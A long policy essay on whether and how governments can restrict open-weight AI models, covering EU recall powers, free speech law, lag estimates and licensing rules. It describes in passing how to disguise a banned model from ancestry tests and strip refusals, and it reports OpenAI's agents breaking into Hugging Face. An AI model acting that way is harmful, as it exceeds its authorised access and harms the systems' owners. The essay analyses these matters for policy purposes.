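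Amodei's alternatives to a ban would still hurt his competitors. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Techdirt accused him of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good" instead of the models themselves. That is unfair to his proposal for safety tests, which would also cover Anthropic's models. The accusation is more justified for his proposals on chips and distillation, which would hold back Chinese developers whether or not a particular model was dangerous.

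The sanctions that officials were considering against Moonshot might have deprived it of money, partners or chips, and so delayed its next model, but they could not have removed Kimi K3 from anyone's computer. China's government has more power over such releases because it can stop its companies from publishing models at all. Uren notes reports that it was considering limits on the export of new open-weight models, and suspects that it will not tolerate increasingly dangerous ones for long.

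### What the European Union could order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and accept binding promises to reduce the risk. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026.

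The developer of a closed model could comply by switching it off for European users, but it is much less clear what compliance would involve once the weights are published. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, the finished products that people build from models. For these products, recall means any measure "aiming to achieve" the product's return or the disabling of its use. If the same definition applies to models, the developer has to try to get the model returned or disabled, but does not have to succeed.

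A developer making a serious attempt to recall an open-weight model might delete the official download pages, end the licence, warn every known customer and ask hosting sites to remove copies. That would go further than Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and careful businesses would probably stop using the model. But the developer cannot reach copies on private disks, and the Commission could hardly fine it for failing to erase them, so in practice a legal recall would be a thorough withdrawal.

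Article 93 also leaves a gap for modified versions, because it applies only to providers. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could therefore use Article 93 to order the original developer to act, but it would need other laws to reach the people who published thousands of such modified versions.

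### Recognising a modified model

Any ban on a named model needs a way to recognise the model after people have compressed or fine-tuned it, because its digital fingerprint will no longer match the original's.

Ancestry tests compare models' weights. If two companies train models independently, the correlation between corresponding weights is close to zero. Fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights usually remain very close to its parent's. Compression rounds the weights but preserves their overall pattern. An examiner with both files can therefore identify an ordinary derivative with great confidence.

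This worked in a 2024 dispute over Llama3-V, a model published by students at Stanford University. Developers in Beijing showed that it closely matched their own MiniCPM model with a little random noise added. Llama3-V could also read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, which the developers had trained MiniCPM to do using unpublished data. The students apologised and withdrew the model.

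Other cases are less clear. In 2025 an anonymous group compared a statistical pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu model and a model from Alibaba. It found a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had copied Alibaba's model. Huawei denied this, and critics objected that unrelated models can also have high correlations. A hosting site might act on such a result, but a criminal court should require much better evidence before imprisoning anyone.

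People who expect a test can also disguise a banned model. They can reorder its internal units without changing its answers, which defeats a simple comparison, although a better test can match the units up again. Merging is harder to deal with, because a mixture of two models resembles both and no natural cut-off separates a derivative from a distantly related model. Training a new model on the banned one's answers, known as distillation, defeats the test altogether because the new model has different weights, yet it may keep much of the dangerous ability.

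A developer can hide a watermark in a model, either as a pattern in the weights or as an unusual reply to a secret phrase. An inspector can try the secret phrase on a hosted model without seeing the weights. Such marks often survive light fine-tuning, but a skilled person can train many of them away. Showing a court how the mark works may also show others how to remove it. The developer has to add the watermark before release, so regulators cannot use this method to identify models that were released without one.

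These methods can help hosting sites find copies made by careless or honest people, but they are much less effective against someone who expects to be investigated. Banning every model with a certain dangerous ability would remove the need to prove which model a file was derived from, but ordinary users would have to run expensive tests to find out whether the file on their laptop was illegal. Britain's offence largely avoids both problems because the prosecutor needs to prove only what somebody made or adapted the tool to do. Training data, file names and advertisements can all be evidence of that purpose.

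### Free speech in the United States

An American ban would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. If courts treated publishing weights as fully protected speech, they would apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The government would have to show that the ban served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Under the milder intermediate scrutiny, it would have to show that the ban served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and fit that purpose reasonably closely.

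The nearest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the program and the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and according to an essay in Lawfare, a district court held that the source code, like the paper, was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

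In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But since code also makes a computer do things, the court applied only intermediate scrutiny. In 2001 a third court used the same reasoning to uphold an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. Opponents of the order printed the code on T-shirts, and the program remained easy to find.

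Weights look less like speech than source code does, because a programmer can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read 750 billion numbers. The essay in Lawfare concludes from this difference that the First Amendment does not protect weights as it protects code. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also argue against protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* treats AI models as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are "pure speech" because people make them out of expression, and that strict scrutiny should therefore apply.

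Files for printing guns may be a closer comparison because, like model weights, they exist mainly to make a machine do something. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted a plastic pistol's design online. People downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department ordered the company to take it down. In 2016 an appeals court let the restriction stand while the company's lawsuit continued, but did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, and several states sued to stop the settlement. The Commerce Department now requires a licence to post certain ready-to-print gun files online, even though export rules generally exempt published software. The government can therefore restrict some published software, but the pistol's design has kept circulating since 2013.

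Vagle's advice to put free-speech protections into any licensing scheme seems sensible while the question is this open, because a law designed for the stricter test should also pass the milder one. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and courts to review their decisions promptly. Similar deadlines would suit a short hold on a model's weights. A narrow ban on distributing a model with a well-documented danger would probably have a fair chance in court, but a ban on private possession, or on every model from one country, would be much harder to defend.

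### Guns, abuse images and encryption

MacCarthy's comparison of a model ban with gun bans is most persuasive for Australia. After a massacre in 1996, Australia banned most rapid-fire rifles and shotguns and bought back about 650,000 guns. It had 13 shootings that each killed at least five victims in the 18 years before the reform, and none in the following 20. Gun deaths were already falling, so researchers still disagree about how much of the overall decline the law caused. But the government could count the guns it bought and melt them down, whereas buying back a copy of a model would achieve nothing because the seller could keep another.

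Child abuse images, like weights, are files that people can copy freely. Nobody knows how much larger the trade would be without the bans, but police often find dangerous offenders through possession cases. The bans can be enforced because the images have almost no lawful use and most countries agree on banning them. Britain also keeps a database of millions of known images, and border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. In a trial with 44 devices whose owners consented, 70% of checks produced useful intelligence. The IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that the communications regulator extended similar automatic matching to more websites in November 2026.

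The matching finds only known files. Border officers could add the most common illegal models to their database, but the matching would miss a newly compressed copy, just as it misses a newly made image.

Export controls on encryption are the clearest failure. An American programmer released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad despite the export rules. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, foreign companies were willing to sell it, and by 2000 the US government had lifted most of the controls. The restrictions also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys that the old rules had required for exports, and that attackers could use them to break into encrypted connections.

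Banning a general model such as Kimi K3 would be more like banning encryption than banning abuse images. Millions of people have good reasons to use the model, foreign suppliers offer it, and honest and dishonest users rely on the same file. A derivative trained specifically to produce abuse images is much easier to ban. The same could be true of one trained to help make pathogens, if licensed laboratories had a legal defence.

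Making possession a crime would still add only modestly to the share of harm that measures taken after release prevent. In the earlier example where determined people cause most of the harm, an order to intermediaries prevents 26% of it, leaving 2% of the original harm from casual misusers and 72% from determined ones. If the threat of prison deters half of the remaining casual misusers and a twentieth of the determined ones, the total prevented rises by 0.5 × 2% + 0.05 × 72% = 4.6 percentage points, to about 31%.

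The police sometimes learn early that someone is planning mass murder, and a ban on possessing certain models would let them arrest that person before they could prove a conspiracy. Britain already uses this approach against terrorism, where collecting information likely to be useful to an attacker is a crime unless the person has a reasonable excuse. The police would still need a tip-off, an informant or a report from a DNA supplier to identify a suspect, and a five-year sentence for possession would not deter someone planning mass murder.

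## Whether defences can improve in time

People who favour waiting for evidence have a second reply to the argument from irreversibility. They argue that society can remove much of the harm without removing the model. Programmers can repair the software that a model is used to attack, and hospitals can learn to detect outbreaks sooner. This is called defensive adaptation, and it does not require finding the copies of the model.

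*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes three points at which such changes can act. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by keeping staff contact details private, which the paper calls avoidance. Defence, which makes an attempt less likely to succeed, includes training staff to recognise such emails and letting only a few people open sensitive files. A remedy is to plant false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen files are less useful to a buyer if the criminal gets in anyway.

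The paper explains how to find measures but makes no claim about how much harm each one prevents. It argues that adaptation usually takes deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths in Britain, for example, fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) argues that adaptation may be the only lasting option. Building the best model costs more each year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists for good would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner would instead treat the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to prepare. The buffer begins once people can clearly foresee the ability, so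 better forecasting lengthens it. A short delay in publishing weights also lengthens it. Toner supports both, but admits that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that keeping models away from people relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Their main evidence is the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and society responded with safer browsers, payments to people who reported flaws, automated testing and faster updates. Tools that find flaws at a scale no human can match have been free to download for years,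 and defenders have made good use of them.

That history is encouraging, but the older tools mostly found flaws and left a skilled person to turn each one into an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the transition was painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and that the American government has done little about it. The government's inaction matters for open weights because the share of harm that later measures prevent (r) depends on what people build and pay for. A regulator who expects society to adapt should therefore be able to say who is building and funding those measures.

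### A comparison of times

Adaptation works best if it is finished before attackers get the model. Defenders can start when a closed model shows them a new ability, and their head start ends when anyone can download a model that matches it. They are in time if

lag + closed window > time to find a weakness + time to fix it + time to install the fix

Suppose a closed model becomes able to break into a common type of server. Five months later, an open-weight developer announces an equally capable model but holds back the weights for two weeks, so defenders have about 165 days before the weights are released. If they need 30 days to find the flaw, 45 to fix it and 60 to get the fix installed, they finish about a month before the release. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year probably won't have the fix installed by then.

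Usually only some defenders will finish in time. If they find 80% of the flaws that matter in time, programmers fix 80% of those, and 80% of users install the fixes, these steps together prevent only about 51% of the harm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the earlier worked example, publishing at once was the better choice only if later measures prevented more than 60% of the harm. Attackers who look for unprotected machines would reduce the 51% further.

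### How far open-weight models lag

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, with that of earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, in February. AISI also used a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

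AISI puts less weight on the network result because it comes from fewer tests, and because a model can stall if it lacks one skill or loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI's follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that the gap has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June.

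*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a slightly longer figure for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI published it in October, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes it as comparing the best current open-weight model with closed models from six to seven months earlier. If Epoch AI counted back from October, that period includes about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so defenders would have had closer to five months before the release.

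The same problem affects the shortest estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability and found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. But anyone had been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro for 29 of those days, so the relevant lag for defenders is the 64 days between the closed model's release and the publication of Kimi's weights. Those 64 days already include any closed window, so defenders cannot add one to them. The paper also found that the best American open-weight model was 175 days behind when it came out. That matters to American industry but gives defenders no extra time, because attackers can download the Chinese model.

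Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore about two months behind in general ability but about five months behind in attacking networks. Long attacks may be harder to master than the tasks in a general index. The measured lag also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones, probably in part because developers can train, deliberately or accidentally, on material that resembles a public test. The lag on a particular task can also differ from the average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated the general lag since January at four months, while Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly.

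Four to seven months is the best available range for planning against cyberattacks, and a careful official would use the lower end. Developers may also have had equally capable models in private before release. This would lengthen the true lag, but the extra time would help only the defenders they told.

### What defenders did with the head start

Cybersecurity has already provided a fairly good test, because Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software by the time GLM-5.3 gave everyone a model with similar abilities. Anthropic both ran the programme and published the count.

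Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the beneficiaries. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An older Anthropic model had led to 22 fixes two releases earlier. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and the company's better methods for steering models and discarding their false alarms. A smaller team would have to develop or copy those methods.

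Mozilla reported that even with this help, the Firefox team had been working around the clock since February. Smaller projects will probably find it harder to keep up. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, and a volunteer who receives fifty reports has to work out which are real before fixing anything. Anthropic's figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws defenders found, not the number fixed.

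Installing the fixes can take even longer. Browsers update themselves, but security cameras, door controls and heating systems often don't, and their owners may not even know which devices they have. An industry executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to these devices. A five-month head start does little to protect a building whose cameras haven't been updated in three years.

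### Every fix is also a clue

Even a perfect head start would cover only the flaws that defenders find and fix before the weights are released. Later fixes can help attackers, because open-source projects usually publish a fix in their code some time before the update reaches users. During this interval, which security specialists call the patch gap, an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who doesn't yet have the update.

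*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the tests behind the earlier finding about GLM-5.3 and Firefox. The researchers set up the model as an unsophisticated hacker might, and gave it only the information available when each version of Firefox came out. GLM-5.3 had to build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who visited it, even if they clicked nothing on the page. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The researchers allowed 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12. Firefox sends out updates once a week, so an attacker could have had a working attack days before users had the fix.

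The attack was harder than it looks from these numbers. The researchers spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, although the team spent about as much on it. Good design can evidently still stop this model, though Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

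They advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster. Secrecy may not help for long. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, when given 21 fixes to the core of Windows, turned eight into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, even though the source code for Windows is not public.

Earlier in the year, the balance between attack and defence had looked better for defenders. Anthropic's researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred times on Firefox flaws it had found, at a cost of about $4,000, and got two crude attacks. Both worked only in a test version of the browser with some of its protections removed. Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it, which favours defenders. By October an open-weight model was breaking into the real browser, so anyone who had judged a summer release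 by the spring result would have been relying on badly outdated evidence.

### How much have attackers gained so far?

Criminals already use AI to improve scam emails and copy websites, but there is less evidence that it has given them new ways to break in. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no rise by September in attacks that use previously unknown flaws. Sanabria guesses that criminals don't bother with new flaws because years-old ones still work well enough. If so, persuading people to install old updates would do more good than finding new flaws, though attackers may change their methods once the old ones stop working.

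Criminals can also use a model for work that software fixes don't affect. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most cybercrime, and that a private model could help with many tasks at once. One person could supervise several AI agents as they break into a network, stay hidden there and spread to other machines. Fixing a browser does little to stop this. Companies would need better monitoring and backups, and staff who know how to respond to a break-in.

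In October 2026, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, including one called PHP2Shell and another involving the code-sharing service GitLab, became known as "Black October". Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, responded in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He writes that reports of overstretched emergency responders look like "the system working", because people and money are moving to the problem. A major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed, but Lambert considers it weak evidence of new harm because that industry has a very long history of hacks. He also expects the number of newly discovered flaws, which has been rising steeply, to take a long time to level off. Responders may not be able to keep up with disclosures at this rate for a year, even if they can for a month.

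### Open-weight models as part of the defence

Defenders use open-weight models too, so removing one would weaken both attacks and the response to them. The best example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. An investigator has to examine malicious code and reconstruct what the attacker did, and a closed model's safeguards can easily misclassify this as an attack.

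The case shows that an open-weight model can be the most useful one in an emergency. It doesn't show that such models help defenders more than attackers on balance, because GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it didn't refuse hacking-related requests, which also makes it useful to criminals. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

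Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by giving vetted investigators a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That works for an organisation that has already been vetted when an attack begins. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai, when it launched GLM-5.3, argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools as well. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but these groups are the most likely to be left out of vetted access, and they maintain much of the software that still needs fixing.

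### When defence takes years

Amodei's worry about biology in his July statement for Anthropic is also about timing, because an attack could be quick while defensive work would take years.

Designing a COVID-19 vaccine took much less time than testing, manufacturing and distributing it. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna had designed its vaccine within days. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year. Britain began vaccinating the public in December, by which time the official death toll had passed 1.5 million. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Better AI might shorten the design step further, but this would save very little time because that step already takes only days.

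The lag between closed and open models also helps defenders much less in biology than in software. A flaw in Firefox is already in the code, so Mozilla can use a closed model to find it before attackers have an equally good model. Vaccine makers cannot start work on a vaccine for a virus that an attacker has not yet chosen, but they can use the lag to prepare defences that work against many viruses.

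Biosecurity researchers have proposed such defences for years. Kevin Esvelt, whose laboratory tested the DNA suppliers, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that a deliberately released virus could outpace even a vaccine developed in 100 days. He recommended good protective masks for essential workers, routine genetic sequencing to detect unfamiliar pathogens, and ultraviolet lights to kill germs in indoor air. Toner lists similar measures and adds medicines that work against whole families of viruses. All of these can be in place before an attack, so the slowest steps would already be done when it began, but a country has to pay for them years before it knows whether it will need them.

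Kapoor and Narayanan reply instead that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information, and that society can add obstacles at each of these steps now, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports them, since few novices finished the core tasks with or without AI. A beginner therefore probably could not use today's models to do what Amodei fears. But he worries about more capable models and more capable people, and the trial provides little evidence about either.

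Even the obstacles take a long time to build. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, but the new American rules on DNA screening do not take full effect until October 2027. On that judgement, one partial measure in one country will take full effect at least two years after the buffer began, while the lag is usually measured in months.

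Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to settle whether attackers have the advantage in biology. Such tests can measure how much a model would speed up an attack, but the strength of defences depends on vaccine factories, stocks of masks and hospital ventilation, which governments would have to measure separately.

### Sexual images of real people

For some harms, such as fake sexual images, defenders have almost nothing to improve. Bernardi and colleagues listed these images among the harms that open-weight models had caused by 2024. A person can't change their face after someone makes such an image, and it would be unreasonable to expect everyone to remove their photographs from the internet. Teaching the public to recognise fakes helps against false news, but a woman whose colleagues pass around a sexual image of her is humiliated even if they all know it is fake.

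The remaining defences are punishment, which may deter some people, and removal of the images. The Take It Down Act, an American law from 2025, requires online platforms to delete such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This limits how far an image spreads, but people can save it before then and repost it elsewhere. The person who made it can also produce a slightly different one in seconds.

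More warning would have made little difference here. An attacker doesn't need the newest model, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 has been good enough for years. For the same reason, one more image generator of similar quality adds little harm (H), and the case for holding it back is weaker than the low value of r suggests. The first open-weight model to produce convincing video of a named person from a single photograph would add more harm, so the case for holding it back would be stronger.

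### What extra time is worth in each case

Adaptation adds a benefit that the earlier condition for holding the weights back left out. That condition counted a delay as useful only if testers discovered the danger. But a delay also gives defenders time, even if the testers find nothing. Let g be the amount by which the extra time raises r. Holding the weights back is then better when

p × H × [q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × g] > D

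With the figures from the earlier example, if a delay raises r by 0.1, publishing at once is the better choice only when r is above 0.7, rather than 0.6.

For browsers and large cloud services, r could plausibly be that high. Their makers find and fix flaws quickly and can update users automatically, and a two-week delay leaves time for two more Firefox updates. If nothing else were at stake, a regulator could reasonably allow the release of many models on that basis. But nobody updates old hospital equipment and building controls, so two more weeks make no difference to them and g is close to zero. For these machines, r will stay low until the owners replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

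In biology, both r and g are small at present. Nobody can refit a hospital's ventilation or test a new antiviral drug during a short delay, so such a delay is worthwhile only if testers are likely to learn something from it. If they find that a model would substantially help someone make a pandemic virus, waiting for defences to catch up could mean withholding the weights for years.

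## Designing rules that act before the weights are out

A government needs legal authority to hold back a dangerous model's weights, whether for weeks or years, and a rule about when to use that authority. The rule can take effect before release and still depend on evidence, such as test results and experience with closed models. The harder questions are how much evidence to require and who must produce it.

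### Four kinds of rule

The mildest rule lets officials and courts act only after a model has done harm. The victim or prosecutor has to prove the harm and connect it to the model, which is difficult if the attacker ran a private copy of an obscure derivative. The rule never blocks a harmless model, but it always comes too late to protect the first victims. A draft bill described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Fear of lawsuits can make a developer more careful before release, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 million.

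In 2024, the NTIA advised a monitoring rule, under which officials restrict models when a warning sign chosen in advance appears. The government has to show that the sign is real, and the rule works badly if the sign first appears in a model that anyone can already download. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), a House bill introduced in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Such a switch would work on a company's servers, but for published weights it would amount to withdrawing them.

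A government can also require tests of every model above some level of capability. The developer has to submit the model, and the government has to use the results to show why the weights should be withheld. Testers may miss a danger, and officials may put the threshold in the wrong place. Officials also need a quick way to decide which models to test. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would use the amount of computing power (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Computing power is easy to count but is a rough guide to danger. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 its hacking skills by training an already public model further, and a rule that counted only the new training might have missed it. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability instead, with evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress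 for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A screening test lasting a few days could identify the models that need a longer one.

Licensing is the strictest rule. Nobody may release a covered model without approval, and to get it the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. Officials will probably refuse too often, because the public blames them for a dangerous model they approved but never hears about a useful one they turned down. If a deadline passes without a decision, the developer can publish under a mandatory testing rule but has to keep waiting under a licensing rule.

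### One model under each rule

Suppose a developer finishes an open-weight model on 1 March and wants to publish it that day. The model has a serious hacking ability that nobody has noticed. Two months after the weights appear, outside researchers discover that a modified version can break into a common type of business server. Criminals start using it a month later.

Suppose a model's weights are released on 1 March, the researchers report their discovery on 1 May, and the first break-ins happen on 1 June. If officials may act only after harm, they can do nothing until 1 June, when people have already been copying the model for 92 days. If the model had been harmless, this rule would have had no downside.

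Under a monitoring rule, the discovery on 1 May is the warning sign. If officials take a week to confirm it, they can order hosting sites and cloud providers to drop the model on 8 May, about three weeks before the first break-ins but 68 days after release. They might have acted sooner if a closed model had shown the same ability in December. But they would have had to test the new model before 1 March to find out whether it had the ability too, which is what a testing rule requires. If a model is harmless, monitoring doesn't burden its developer or users unless officials misread a sign.

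A testing rule with a 30-day limit delays the release of the weights until 31 March while testers try to modify and misuse the model. If they find the hacking ability, the developer withholds the weights, and the makers of the server software can start on a fix before any criminal has the model. If the fix takes 45 days and customers need another 60 to install it, the developer could ask again in mid-July. If the testers find nothing, the developer releases the weights on 31 March and researchers discover the danger on 31 May, a month later than they would have without the rule. The rule would also delay the release of a harmless model by 30 days.

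Licensing officials with 90 days would have more time to find the danger and refuse the licence, and would decide on 30 May. If they missed the danger, the weights would be released that day and the danger would be discovered on 30 July. If the model were harmless, the public would still wait three months for it and might never get it.

For a rough comparison in the units of the earlier worked example, suppose that later measures prevent 20% of the harm if officials wait for victims, and 30% under the other three rules because officials act sooner. Thirty days of testing loses 3 units of use and reveals half of all dangerous models, but officials also block 1% of harmless ones. Ninety days of licensing loses 10 units and reveals 70% of dangerous models, but officials also refuse 5% of harmless ones. Permanently blocking a harmless model loses 200 units.

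The table gives the expected loss for three models. The ordinary model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and the hacking model a 5% chance, and either could do 1,000 units of harm. The pathogen model also has a 5% chance of being dangerous, but it could do 5,000 units of harm, and later measures prevent only 10% of that under every rule.

| Rule | Ordinary model | Hacking model | Pathogen model |
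|---|---|---|---|
| Act only after harm | 4 | 40 | 225 |
| Monitor and restrict | 3.5 | 35 | 225 |
| Test above a threshold | 6.7 | 22.4 | 117.4 |
| License each release | 21 | 30 | 87 |

The argument for a threshold is that testing every model would be a mistake, because for an ordinary model the loss from delay is greater than what the tests save. Licensing does best only for the pathogen model, and only because its 90-day review finds more than the 30-day test. If the longer review found no more, the licensing figure for that model would rise to 132, and the shorter test would be better there too.

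The burden of proof on officials can also grow with the length of the delay. A worrying screening result could be enough for the first 30 days. To hold the weights back longer, officials would have to say what the tests found, and an independent panel or court could check it. Officials could then order a short delay without proof of catastrophe, and a developer would never have to prove that its model is safe.

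### American policy in December 2026

American policy has moved far from the NTIA's advice, but mainly for closed models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

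An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. With the figures above for the hacking model, going from 30 to 90 days would add 7 units of lost use. To make up for that, testers would have to find at least 70% of dangerous models instead of 50%, even if they blocked no additional harmless ones.

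Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The think tank has long opposed Trump, but its reading is hard to fault, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its main product will probably feel obliged to comply with the government's next request.

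The administration reportedly finished its voluntary review framework in August but, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not tell which models the framework covers (*The Many Open Questions*). Three people familiar with it had told Politico that it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Hess (2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies (*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

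So the government examines closed models, which it could later switch off, but exempts open-weight models, which it could not. Özcan and colleagues had warned in 2025 against a similar two-tier system in Europe, in which closed models would face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open ones very little. There is a good case for exempting weaker models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind the closed leaders when it came out, and stronger Chinese models were already available, so a 30-day hold would have delayed its users and protected almost nobody. But a capability threshold would exempt weaker models anyway, whereas an exemption for all open-weight models would still apply if an American company published the most capable model in the world.

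OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also signed an accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. Meta's auditors could examine its open-weight releases, but Thinking Machines and Reflection AI are not among the signatories.

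Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even when only the company's own staff would use them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and, like MONITOR, would rely on independent organisations for verification.

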